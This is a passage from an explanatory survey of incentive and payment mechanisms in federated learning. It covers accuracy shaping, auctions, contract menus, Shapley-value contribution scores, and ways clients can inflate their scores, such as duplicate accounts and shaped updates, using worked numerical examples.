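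The guarantee also requires the shared model to be more accurate than any model a client could train alone. Bornstein and colleagues say this condition may fail for a client whose data is very different from the majority's, although it held in all their experiments.

Data quality hardly affects the reward. A client whose data could only train a poor model earns as much money per data point as anyone else. It even gets more accuracy per point, because small improvements to a poor model are worth little to the client, so the server has to offer larger ones to cover the client's costs. The client can then reach the full model with fewer points.

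RealFM also makes the count of data points less reliable. Bornstein and colleagues criticise the earlier rule for making clients share data with the server, which defeats the purpose of federated learning. In RealFM, each client keeps its data and reports the number of points it used, its cost and its benefit curve, and the server has to trust all three reports.

### Withholding accuracy during training

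Accuracy shaping gives out weaker models at the end of training. In ordinary federated averaging this may be too late, because the server sends every client the current shared model in each round, and a free-rider can keep the last one it received. *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* (Wu, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and adjusts the reward in every round instead.

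In this scheme, each client keeps its own version of the model. After each round, the server sends the client an average of its own update and a random selection of the others'. The size of the selection depends on the client's contribution relative to a ceiling the server sets in advance. Suppose there are eleven clients and the ceiling is 1,000 records. In the strictest setting, a client that contributes 500 records gets the updates of five of the other ten. The server can soften the rule with a sharing coefficient. At a middle setting, the same client would get eight.

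They considered comparing each client with the largest contributor instead of a fixed ceiling, but found that everyone could then settle on contributing equally little. But a fixed ceiling gives clients no reason to exceed it.

Wu and colleagues prove that larger contributors get a better guarantee on their final model. They also found that, because the clients no longer start each round from the same model, weak updates from low contributors spread, and even the largest contributor's model may never reach the best possible result. To fix this, they send every client a common reference model in some rounds, chosen at random. Every model, including a small contributor's, then approaches the optimum if training goes on long enough and contributions don't shrink too fast, so the reward for contributing is mostly getting a good model sooner.

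The scheme works with any measure of contribution. If the server uses dataset size, a client that fabricates data gets the best updates. If it uses a score for the quality of each update, the scheme rewards quality to the extent that the score can detect it.

*Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Kong, Li and Zhou, 2022) had already proposed a version in which the server needs no reports from clients. The server tests every client's model on its own clean data and ranks the results. Each client then gets a combination of its own model and all those ranked below it, so the lowest-ranked client gets back only its own. The proof assumes that data quality depends only on the amount of data. The ranking doesn't depend on the number of records, though, and a client with careless labels would usually train a weaker model and rank lower. Of the schemes here, this one responds most directly to data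 quality.

The server needs test data that resembles the whole federation's data, which Wu and colleagues consider impractical, and an honest client with unusual records may rank near the bottom. A client that sends back the model it received may not rank last, because that model already reflects other clients' training.

### When it matters whose data it is

In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) assume that a record's value depends on who supplies it. They trained classifiers on mixtures of two clients' handwritten characters, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The first client's error fell steadily as more of the examples came from its own data. They therefore assume that each client wants the shared model to be accurate enough on its own kind of data.

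One of their examples has two clients, which could be hospitals. Suppose 98% of hospital A's patients have one illness and 2% have another, while at hospital B the proportions are reversed. Each hospital wants an error rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, so the model has to learn both illnesses. If each contributes one record, the two records have a 96% chance of covering both illnesses, which is enough. But if B contributes nothing, A needs about 150 records to be 95% sure of including its rarer illness. This is also an equilibrium, since A can't meet its target with fewer records and B meets its target without contributing any.

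In this example the low-cost outcome is also an equilibrium, so the hospitals might reach it. Procaccia and colleagues show that in other cases even the best equilibrium costs many times more than cooperation, with no upper limit on the ratio. Sometimes no equilibrium exists unless clients randomise their choices.

Their solution is a planner that tells each client how many records to supply. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but they give a fast method that comes reasonably close. The planner needs to know what each client's data looks like, and a client might misdescribe its data to get a lighter load. To prevent this, the planner refunds each client the exact cost of the records it supplies, plus or minus a fixed amount. A client then gains nothing from a lighter load, so reporting honestly is its best choice whatever the others do. Somebody has to fund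 the refunds, though the planner can recover some of the money through the fixed amounts.

The guarantee covers only lies about the data's distribution. It assumes that the planner knows the cost per record, that labels are correct, and that clients supply the data the planner tells them to. Procaccia and colleagues leave checking what clients supply to cryptographic proofs and auditable records. A client that invented its records would keep the refund as profit. It would have some reason not to, because the model may fail on its patients if nobody supplies real records of them. Clients with identical data don't have this incentive.

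*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) gives every pair of clients a weight for how useful one's data is to the other, and uses these weights to compare two ways of moving money between clients without outside funds. The first pays each client so that its total benefit equals its Shapley value, which leads clients to collect too much data. The Shapley value also counts orders in which the client joins early, when the federation has little data and each point is worth more, so the client gets credit for value it wouldn't add to the actual federation.

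The other, an externality mechanism, in effect refunds each client's costs and charges it according to how much it benefits from the pooled data. This leads to the amount of data that is best for the clients as a group, as in the last row of the earlier table. It also leaves every client at least as well off as training alone, provided that nobody's data harms anyone else and each client's data is useful to at least three clients. The Shapley payments can leave a client worse off than training alone, even if its data helps others. However, they match each client's benefit to its contribution, which the externality mechanism generally doesn't.

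The weights represent something close to data quality. Alkarmi and colleagues mention clients whose contributions are worth less because they add noise to protect privacy. But the weights are fixed in advance and clients choose only how much data to give, so the model can't show whether payment would make them careful.

### Clients who adjust or leave

In most of these models, clients choose their dataset size once, before training starts. Maleki and colleagues instead let clients change it every round. Each client compares the benefit of an extra record with its cost, adjusts its dataset size slightly in the better direction, and sends the server the new size along with its model. The server doesn't need to know any client's costs. Under certain conditions, the sizes settle at a Nash equilibrium.

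The scheme adds no reward beyond the shared model, so many clients can still contribute nothing at equilibrium. In a simulation with five clients, three used all the data they could and two used none. When each client's benefit counted as a loss to the others, as it might among competitors, only two stayed. In the simulations with shared gains, a client's benefit depends on which categories the others' records cover, which is one part of quality, but a client can change only the number of records.

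Some clients leave because the shared model is worse for them than their own, rather than because of the cost of data. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep these clients by changing each client's weight in the average. The server tells a client its current weight, which the client uses to work out the shared model without its own update. The client then mixes that model with its update in different proportions and tests the mixtures on some of its own data. It reports how its accuracy changes with its weight and the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible.

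This approach gives more weight to clients that are harder to satisfy. Yashwanth and colleagues assume that clients report their thresholds truthfully, but a client could report a stricter threshold than it needs in order to get a larger weight. An honest client with bad labels could cause a similar problem. Its test data would probably contain the same errors, so a good shared model would score poorly on that data, and the server might then give the client's update more weight.

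## Truthful reports of cost and quality: auctions and contracts

Accuracy shaping requires the server to know what each client's data costs, and a client that overstates its cost can get the full model while contributing far fewer records. To encourage honest reports, researchers have borrowed from economics both auctions, in which clients compete on price, and contracts, in which they choose from a list of deals. Papers on both often call their mechanisms truthful, but the word usually covers only one of the things a client could lie about.

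### Cost, quality and effort

Suppose a hospital offers to train on its 1,000 labelled scans, which costs it 3 per scan. It can lie about its cost by claiming 5, in the hope of a higher price. It can lie about quality by saying that specialists labelled the scans when students did. It can lie about effort by promising ten passes over the data and making only one.

Adverse selection is the problem of facts hidden when a client joins, such as its cost and quality, while moral hazard is the problem of hidden choices it makes afterward, such as how much effort to put in. A server can sometimes uncover a hidden fact by offering deals that only some clients would want, but it can influence a hidden choice only by making payment depend on something the choice affects.

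Even a guarantee that clients report their costs truthfully may be incomplete. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) describes an auction in which clients sell some of their privacy. A client's cost is the value it puts on each unit of privacy multiplied by its privacy budget, the number of units it gives up. The paper treats truthful reports of the value and the budget as separate requirements, because an auction that makes it best for a client to report its value truthfully may still leave it free to misstate its budget.

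### Why an honest bid is the best bid

In a reverse auction, the sellers bid and the lowest bid wins. Suppose a server needs one client for a job, and three clients could do it at costs of 3, 5 and 7. If the server paid the winner its own bid, the client with the lowest cost would try to guess the next-lowest bid and bid just below it.

Under a second-price rule, the winner instead receives the lowest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the client with a cost of 3 wins and receives 5, a profit of 2. Bidding 4 would leave its payment unchanged, and bidding 6 would lose it the job. The client with a cost of 5 could win only by bidding below 3, and would then receive 3, a loss of 2. A client's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it does, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

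The server pays 5 for work that costs 3, and the difference is what it pays to learn the costs. The auction also requires that the clients not collude. If the client with a cost of 5 agreed to bid 7, the winner would get 7, and the two could share the extra 2.

For data, the more serious problem is that the auction favours low costs and careless work costs less, so the ranking has to include quality.

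### FAIR: quality from past rounds

*FAIR* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt at this for federated learning. It scores a client's work in a round by the drop in the model's error, multiplied by the number of records the client used. The drop is the shared model's error on test data at the start of the round minus the error of the client's trained model on the client's own records at the end.

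The server has to choose clients before it sees their work, so it predicts each client's score from earlier rounds. The latest score has a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by a fixed factor for each round of age. With a factor of 0.5 and scores of 10, 20 and then 40 in the last three rounds, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the predicted score, a weighted average, is 30. A plain average would give about 23. Discounting old scores lets a client that has cleaned up its labels raise its predicted score quickly.

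Each client then bids a price. The server ranks clients by predicted quality per unit of price and accepts them from the top until the budget runs out. The best-ranked loser's price per unit of quality sets the rate for every winner. Suppose the budget is 12:

| Client | Predicted quality | Bid | Bid per unit of quality | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Q | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 4 |
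| R | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

Accepting all three at R's rate would cost 14, so R loses and P and Q get 0.20 per unit. As in the simple auction, neither winner's payment depends on its own bid.

As printed, however, the rule can reward underbidding and exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 12, Q's true cost is 6 and R bids 10. If Q bids 6, paying P and Q at Q's rate of 0.30 would cost 15, so only P wins. If Q bids 4, both win, and R's bid sets the rate at 0.50. Q then receives 10 for work that costs it 6, and the server owes 25 in total. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the best-ranked loser stays the same whatever Q bids. Capping the rate at the budget divided by the winners' total quality, here 0.24, would fix both problems.

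In a simulation with 20 clients, five had wrong labels on 5% to 50% of their records. A model trained with FAIR's auction reached 76% accuracy at recognising house numbers, against 45% when the server ranked clients by price alone or by records per unit of price. The quality score helped the server avoid clients with bad labels, at least when clients reported honestly.

But the score depends on two numbers that the server has to take from the client: how many records the client used, and the error on records that only the client can see. A client that understates the error or overstates the count raises both its ranking and its payment. Deng and colleagues call an auction truthful if clients gain nothing by bidding above their cost, so their definition doesn't cover either lie. The server could instead calculate a score itself, for example to pay clients by Shapley value, but that brings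 other problems.

Tan and colleagues leave a similar gap in their auction for vehicles. Each vehicle reports the energy training would take and the strength of its radio link. The server chooses the group whose data quality minus energy is highest. It takes a deposit from each winner to discourage quitting halfway, and pays a fixed reward at the end. The server sets the deposit so that a vehicle's profit equals the amount its presence adds to the total, which makes it best to report energy honestly. However, the total includes the vehicle's own data quality, which is calculated from the category counts it reports, so a vehicle that makes its data look better by 10 earns 10 more.

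### Contract menus

A server can offer several deals, each designed to be the one a particular type of client prefers, instead of asking clients what type they are. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya consider such menus the most common use of contract theory in federations with a central server, which acts as the employer. In *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (2019), for example, a client's type is the quality of its data. The menu must be individually rational, and no client may prefer a deal meant for another type.

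Early contract menus addressed hidden quality but left clients free to slack off after signing. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to cover effort too in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*. A client pays a registration fee, trains, and submits its model, which the server tests on its own data. If the model passes, the client gets the reward in its contract. If it fails, the client gets nothing and loses the fee.

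The chance of passing is θ × e, where θ is the quality of the client's data and e is its effort, both between 0 and 1. Effort costs (c/2) × e². The client's utility is therefore

θ × e × reward − fee − (c/2) × e².

A client maximizes its utility by choosing effort θ × reward / c, so it puts in more effort when its data is better or the reward is larger. Suppose c is 32, and clients have either poor data (θ = 0.5) or good data (θ = 1). The table shows each client's utility at that effort.

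| Client | Small deal: fee 1, reward 16 | Large deal: fee 12, reward 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | 0 | −8 |
| Good data | 3 | 4 |

A client with good data takes the large deal and makes full effort. A client with poor data would lose money on the large deal, because it would pass only a quarter of the time and forfeit the fee of 12 the rest of the time. It takes the small deal or stays out, since its profit is zero either way. The server can therefore infer the client's type from its choice.

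All of this depends on the test, because if the server had to accept a client's word that its model had passed, both types would choose the large deal, do no training, and make 20. To set the fees properly, the server also needs to know the cost of effort and roughly how common each type is.

The test has to reflect the quality of the client's data, which is difficult when clients differ. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Tian and colleagues found that a model with 93% accuracy on a client's own data reached only 46% on the server's, so they set the pass marks between 23% and 41%. Such low marks may let careless clients through, while an honest client with very unusual records could still fail and lose its fee. The shared model that clients receive also improves over time, and once it is accurate enough to pass, a client can return it unchanged. Tian and colleagues suggest raising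 the pass mark slightly each round, which helps only if the mark stays above the shared model's accuracy.

Menus tend to serve the server's interests. Under the best menu, the lowest type gets just enough to take part, and better types keep some information rent. In this example, a client with good data must gain at least 3 from the large deal, because it would gain 3 from the small one.

### FACT: a prize for the middle cost

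FACT, from *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024), addresses the problem of clients exaggerating their costs in order to contribute less. Any client that wants to join can, without an auction or a menu of contracts. In the paper's model, a client training alone collects a number of records proportional to one over the square root of its cost, so a client that claims four times its true cost appears to need only half as many records.

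The server first works out how many records a client would use if it trained alone, given the cost it reports. It then charges the client a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between that number and the number it uses. This stops free-riding if clients report their costs truthfully, but a client that claims four times its true cost can supply half as much data without penalty.

To discourage the lie, FACT adds a contest. Each client pays a fee equal to what it would gain by joining the federation instead of training alone. After training, the server sorts the clients at random into groups of three. The client in each group whose reported cost lies between the other two wins three times the average fee, leaving its own out of the sum, and the other two get nothing. Winners end up better off than if they had trained alone, and losers no worse off, because the server deducts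 any penalty from the fee. Nearly all the fees go back to the clients as prizes, so the server needs no money of its own.

A client can't affect the size of its prize, but its report affects its chance of being in the middle. That chance is highest if it reports the median of all clients' costs. Bornstein and colleagues assume that clients know nothing about each other's costs, so each thinks any other client's cost is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. Each therefore believes that its own cost is the median and that reporting it honestly gives the best chance of winning.

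This is a strong assumption, because a small clinic usually knows that its costs are higher than a large hospital's and would do better to report a typical cost. The clients' beliefs also can't all be right, since a client at the median has a one in two chance of landing between two randomly chosen others, but only one client in three can win. The paper calls honesty a dominant strategy, but it is best only for clients that hold the assumed belief and don't collude.

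In experiments with 16 clients, FACT cut the average client's loss, which combines the model's error and the cost of data, by a factor of up to 3 on photos and 4 on handwritten digits, compared with training alone. In a simulated group of ten hospitals training a model to diagnose skin cancer, the loss was 66% lower. Clients also gained most when they reported their true costs, but this result is less informative because the simulation drew rivals' costs from a bell curve centred on each client's own true cost, which matches the belief that the theory assumes.

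FACT does not check the quality of the records. It also requires the true number of records each client used, because both the penalty and the fee depend on it. A client that reports its cost honestly can therefore still gain by inventing records.

### Paying for information instead of records

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) aims to get honest reports of both cost and quality. A buyer purchases the records themselves to estimate a quantity, such as an average. Sellers differ in their cost per record and in the noise in their records. In the simplest case, the noise is the variance, the average squared distance of records from their mean. With n records of variance V, the expected squared error of the estimate is V/n.

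The buyer scores each seller by cost per unit of information, which is the price per record multiplied by the variance, and the lowest score wins. Suppose seller A has a price of 2 and a variance of 1, and seller B has a price of 1 and a variance of 4. To get an error of 0.01, the buyer needs 100 records from A, which cost 200, or 400 from B, which cost 400. A's score is 2 and B's is 4, so A wins.

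If the buyer knows the variances, it can run a second-price auction on these scores:

price per record = runner-up's score / winner's variance

number of records = winner's variance × √(β / runner-up's score)

Here β is the weight the buyer puts on error, and the second line gives the number of records that best balances error against payment at that price. If β is 40,000, so that an error of 0.01 counts as a loss of 400, A sells 100 records at 4 each and makes a profit of 200. A's bid affects neither the price nor the number of records, so bidding its true cost is a dominant strategy.

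This fails if sellers report their own variance and nobody checks it. If B claims a variance of 0.25, its score falls to 0.25 and it beats A.

| | Both honest, A wins | B claims 0.25, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Price per record | 4 | 8 |
| Records sold | 100 | 35 |
| Total payment | 400 | 283 |
| Winner's profit | 200 | 247 |
| Error the buyer expects | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Actual error | 0.010 | 0.113 |

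The buyer pays less in total but gets an error 11 times as large as A's data would have given. A also has a reason to lie. The total payment is √(β × runner-up's score), so it doesn't depend on the winner's variance, but claiming a lower variance reduces the number of records the winner has to deliver. By claiming 0.5, A could deliver 50 records instead of 100 and still get 400.

### Checking the delivered data

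To prevent this, Hu and colleagues have the buyer estimate the variance from the records it receives. If the estimate is higher than the seller claimed, the buyer cancels the payment and the seller bears the cost of the records. B's 35 records would show a variance of around 4, sixteen times its claim, and B would lose 35. A smaller lie would earn B little even without the check. To beat A, B has to claim a variance below 2. If it claimed 1.9, it would have to deliver 269 records for a profit of about 14, and 269 records are easily enough to tell a variance of 1.9 from one of 4.

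If the buyer could measure the variance exactly, reporting both cost and variance honestly would be a dominant strategy. With a limited number of records, however, the estimate is sometimes too high by chance, so a test that cancels payment whenever the estimate exceeds the claimed variance fails an honest seller about half the time. Seller A would then expect 200 in payment against 200 in costs, and would have no reason to take part. In general, honest selling is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is at least the seller's score divided by the runner-up's. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a test that allows a margin for chance. If an honest seller fails only 5% of the time, A can expect a profit of 180.

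Because some risk remains, the best report isn't exactly the truth. Hu and colleagues prove that, whatever the other sellers report, a seller does almost as well as possible by claiming a slightly higher variance than it has and bidding slightly more than its cost. If A ran a 5% risk of failing, for example, it would bid about 2.11 instead of 2. If all sellers report this way, they are in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no seller can gain more than a small amount by changing its report. The distortions shrink towards zero as the buyer puts more weight on accuracy and buys more records. The proof excludes sellers at the upper limits of cost and variance, who can't raise their reports.

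The lack of competition still increases the buyer's combined loss from error and payment, which is 800 in the example but would have been 566 if the buyer had bought from A at cost. A closer competitor to A would close this gap, but more records don't.

Hu and colleagues simulated ten sellers of picture labels, which the buyer used to measure how often people agree with a classifier. Sellers could exaggerate how many independent people had labelled each picture, for instance by reusing labels. Without a test of these claims, the seller they studied did best by exaggerating as much as possible. With a lenient test, it did best by staying close to the truth, and with a stricter test, by understating its quality considerably. The simulation assumed that the other sellers were honest and that this seller reported its cost truthfully, so it tested only lies about quality.

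The mechanism covers cost and quality but not effort, because it treats each seller's quality as fixed. The buyer keeps the data even when it cancels payment, so a dishonest buyer could gain by falsely reporting that honest sellers' data was poor. The mechanism also has the buyer purchase everything from a single seller, which makes sense when one number captures quality but not when clients hold different kinds of data, as they do in most federations.

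The check also needs the delivered records, which a federated server never receives. A client could report the variance of its own data, but the server would have no more reason to believe this figure than the original claim. Unless the server can audit clients in some other way, for instance at random, B can claim 0.25 and win.

Having the records isn't enough to verify their quality either. A variance test measures how much the records scatter, so a seller could easily pass it by inventing 35 nearly identical values.

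## Contribution scores from a test set, and how clients can inflate them

A federated server can't inspect its clients' records, but it can test their updates. Most scoring methods rate each client by how much its updates improve the model on a test set of clean, correctly labelled records that the server holds. The server then doesn't have to trust what clients say about their labels or costs.

The server needs to see each client's update separately to score it. Secure aggregation prevents this, and if clients compute their own scores instead, selfish ones can misreport them, as *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out.

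### Scoring one client at a time

The simplest score is the error of the client's own trained model on the test set. Another, called leave-one-out, compares the shared model with one built without the client:

score of client i = v(all clients) − v(all clients except i)

Here v is the value of a model on the test set, such as its accuracy or the drop in its error.

The earlier example of three hospitals predicting length of stay shows how both scores can mislead. The model's prediction starts at 4 days and settles at 5.6, the average over all the hospitals' records. Suppose the test records also average 5.6 days, and a model's error is the squared difference between its prediction and 5.6.

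| Hospital | Error of its own model, first round | Error of its own model, end of training | Leave-one-out score, first round | Leave-one-out score, training repeated in full without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 records, average 8) | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| B (300 records, average 4) | 2.56 | 0.64 | −0.43 | 0.47 |
| C (600 records, average 6) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

In the first round, hospital A has the best model because its unusually long stays pull the prediction quickly in the right direction. By the end of training, the same data pulls the prediction too far, and A has the worst model. Hospital B looks harmful in the first round because its data happens to agree with the starting model, so its update of 0 slows the others down. But training without B from the beginning would have left the model at about 6.3 days instead of 5.6, a larger error than leaving out either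 of the other hospitals would cause.

### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out measures what a client adds after everyone else has joined, so two clients with the same useful data can both score zero. The Shapley value instead averages what a client adds over all the orders in which the clients could join. With n clients, it is

score of client i = sum over groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

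|S| is the number of clients in the group S, and n! is the number of orders in which n clients can join. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the clients in S join before i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining them.

Suppose a new federation has two clients, A and C. Training on A's data alone improves test performance by 0.7 over the untrained model, training on C's alone improves it by 0.5, and training on both improves it by 0.8. A adds 0.7 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. C adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

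The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all four of these properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the model that all the clients train together.
- Symmetry: two clients that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Null player: a client that adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- Linearity: if the server adds two measures of value together, each client's score is the sum of its scores under the two measures.

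In the example, 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8. Leave-one-out would give A 0.3 and C 0.1, which leaves half the value unassigned.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that it needs the value of all 2^n groups that can be formed from n clients, which means 1,024 groups for ten clients and more than a million for twenty. Strictly speaking, each group needs its own complete training run.

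### Duplicate clients

The four axioms describe a fair division among a given set of clients. They don't stop a client from changing the set.

Suppose A registers a second account, B, with a copy of its data. A and B together gain 0.7, the same as either alone, and adding C to either or both raises the gain to 0.8. C now joins first in a third of the orders, where it adds 0.5, and joins after A or B in the rest, where it adds 0.1. Its score falls from 0.3 to (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.233. A and B get about 0.283 each, so A's total across both accounts rises from 0.5 to about 0.567.

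The model is no better, but A has gained 0.067 at C's expense. All four axioms still hold. A and B add the same amounts and get the same score, and the three scores add up to 0.8. The Shapley value is therefore fair to accounts but not incentive-compatible for the people who open them.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that this problem is general when a client adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it, and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. The copying client's total then never falls as it adds accounts. The first copy brings the biggest gain, and the total approaches the value of the client's data alone, here 0.7.

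They compare the Shapley value, which gives equal weight to every order in which clients could join, with leave-one-out and with the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every group of clients. The table shows all three for the example.

| Accounts A holds | Shapley: A's total | Shapley: C | Banzhaf: A's total | Banzhaf: C | Leave-one-out: A's total | Leave-one-out: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
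| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.233 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 0.136 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

Han and colleagues show that copying data never raises a client's total score under the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out. But leave-one-out also gives nothing to honest clients whose data happens to match, and the Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the value of the model, so the server has to decide what to do with the difference.

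If the server divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores, the Banzhaf value no longer protects the budget. With one account, A has 0.5 of a total of 0.8, or 62.5% of the budget. With two accounts, A's total is unchanged but C's score is lower, so A gets about 71%. The same copy would also raise A's share from 62.5% to about 71% under the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value protects the budget only if the server pays a fixed price per point, or if A makes so many copies that its own score collapses.

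In a small experiment, *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) gave an honest party pictures of the digits 0 and 8 and another party pictures of 2 and 8. As the second party entered up to four copies of itself, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. Replacing accuracy with a different measure of value removed the gain from copying.

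### Cheaper scores, round by round

The server can avoid training a model for every group by reusing the updates it already has. In each round, it adds the average update of one group of clients to the current shared model and tests the result. It repeats this for every group, calculates each client's Shapley value for the round, and sums these values across rounds. With ten clients and 60 rounds, this takes about 61,000 tests but no extra training.

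Testing every group is still slow for larger federations, so the server can sample a limited number of joining orders at random. GTG-Shapley, a widely used method, also skips rounds in which the shared model barely improves, and stops testing an order once the later clients add almost nothing. It chooses the orders so that each client appears equally often near the front.

*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) uses linearity to add up a client's Shapley values from separate rounds. Linearity doesn't make this sum equal to the client's Shapley value for the whole training run, because every group of clients in a later round starts from a model that all the clients have already helped to train.

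Hospital B shows how large the difference can be. Its Shapley value for the first round is −0.40. Its leave-one-out score also starts negative and turns positive only in the fourth round, and the running total stays below zero until the tenth. A server that stopped after nine rounds would score B as slightly harmful, although leaving B out of the whole run would do the most damage.

*TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) compared several fast approximations with a reference Shapley value, computed by repeating the training for every group of clients. The tests used eight clients and ten rounds, and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On photos, adding up complete round-by-round Shapley values gave 0.95 when clients had datasets of different sizes, but −0.50 when they had different shares of wrong labels. GTG-Shapley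 gave −0.19 and 0.24 in the same two tests, and −0.38 when clients held different classes. On pictures of clothing, with similar clients, it gave 0.83. The individual figures are uncertain because Anada and colleagues ran each test only once and rankings of nearly equal clients change easily. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a fast approximation ranks clients as the full calculation would.

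Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested whether scores follow label quality. They gave five clients similar photos and randomised 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels, respectively. With ordinary federated averaging, GTG-Shapley gave about 20% of the total score to the client with perfect labels, about 19% to the client with entirely random labels, and the most, about 22%, to the client with 75% random labels. These are averages over ten runs, and the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so in effect the scores did not distinguish good labels from bad.

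A second score, which doesn't use a test set, did better. It measures how closely the direction of a client's update matches that of the shared model's update. It ranked the five clients in the right order, from 21.5% for the client with perfect labels to 17.3% for the one with random labels.

But that ranking depended on how the server combined the updates. Pejo and colleagues also tried Krum, a rule designed to resist hostile clients by using only the update closest to its neighbours. Under Krum, the two clients with the worst labels got the highest scores. Overall, they found that the aggregation rule can substantially change clients' scores, though in their tests this applied mostly to the score based on direction. The GTG-Shapley scores rarely changed by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because they varied so much from run to run.

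### Lying during the calculation

Full retraining gives the most faithful scores, but it also gives clients more chances to cheat, because they have to train again for every group. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the server divides each client's data into blocks and scores every block. A client's total score is then higher if groups containing most of its data do well and groups containing only a little do badly. Since the client does its own part of the training, it can inflate its score by training properly for the first kind of group and carelessly for the second.

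Zheng and colleagues simulated this with three clients, 11 or 12 blocks and 90 runs. With federated averaging, the lying client's Shapley value rose by 139%, from about 0.30 to 0.72. In a setting where clients held different records and different kinds of information about them, it rose by 210%. Leave-one-out scores rose more than 500-fold, but they started near zero. The false scores also made data selection worse. A model trained on the two highest-scoring blocks was 83.5% accurate, compared with 89.9% when every client was honest.

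Truth-Shapley addresses this by first scoring whole clients, using only groups in which each client supplies either all of its data or none. It then divides each client's score among its blocks. A client can no longer gain by training badly for some groups, and in the experiments the lie had no effect. Honesty is guaranteed to be a client's best choice on average, given what it believes about the others and provided it believes that its real dataset trains the best model.

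This covers lies during scoring, but not data fabricated from the start. A client can also still gain by creating duplicate accounts, because Truth-Shapley divides value between clients by the ordinary Shapley formula. In the earlier example, A would still raise its total to 0.567.

### Shaping the update

Round-by-round scores prevent this lie because the client trains once per round and the server does the rest. But the client still decides what update to send.

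Pejo and colleagues tested two attacks with five clients, using federated averaging with GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out scores. In the first, a client adjusts its update to perform as well as possible on the server's test set. On income records, with similar data across clients, the attack roughly doubled the client's GTG-Shapley score in the third round and more than tripled its leave-one-out score. Across the rounds and settings they tested, the increase was statistically significant in all but one case.

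The attack often lowered the shared model's error as well. Pejo and colleagues therefore question whether it is an attack, and suggest that the client deserves its higher score because its update is better by the agreed measure. That seems right only if the test records represent future ones, because training on the test records lowers the error on them even if the model does not improve on others.

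In the second attack, a client tries to lower a particular rival's score while limiting the damage to the shared model. The attack worked best when the clients' data differed, because it is easier to find an update that harms only one client when that client's data is unusual. On income records with similar clients, most of the changes were not significant. The attacker's own score fell by more than its target's in every case, so only a client that cares about its rival's loss would do this. Repeating the attack over many rounds made the shared model's error grow sharply, which the server could easily notice.

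Both attacks require the attacker to know a lot. It must see the other clients' updates before sending its own, which might happen if one client hosts the server or has help from the network provider. It must also know the scoring method and at least part of the test set. The attacker needed the whole test set to raise its own score, but 1% to 3% of it was enough to harm a rival.

### ACE: scoring well without good data

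*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs much less information. The attacker knows only the server's scoring method and the shared models that the server sends to every client. It uses the recent models to estimate how the shared model will change, and sends an update based on that estimate instead of on its own data.

The hospital example shows why this can work. Once the shared prediction has settled at 5.6, a client that has no records and returns the model unchanged has an error of 0 on the test set. The models that the three real hospitals trained have errors of 1.44, 0.64 and 0.04. If the server scores each client's own model, the client with no data gets the highest score.

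Xu and colleagues trained on three image datasets, usually with ten clients, and used five scoring methods. Three relied on a test set: round-by-round Shapley values, leave-one-out, and the accuracy of each client's own model. The other two compared the direction of updates. The attacker was the client that would have scored lowest if it had been honest.

When clients held different numbers of image classes, ACE raised the attacker's score under all five methods. In one test that scored each client's own model, the attacker went from last place to second. Simpler tricks, such as sending back the previous round's change with some noise, left it in last place. In further tests with 10, 20 and 50 clients, the attacker finished first in 14 of 18 settings. Honest training took between 7 and 271 times as much computation as the attack.

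The shared model's accuracy was never more than 1.4 percentage points below the result with honest clients, and it was sometimes higher because the attacker's estimate replaced an update trained on poor data. But clients with better data still lose part of their reward.

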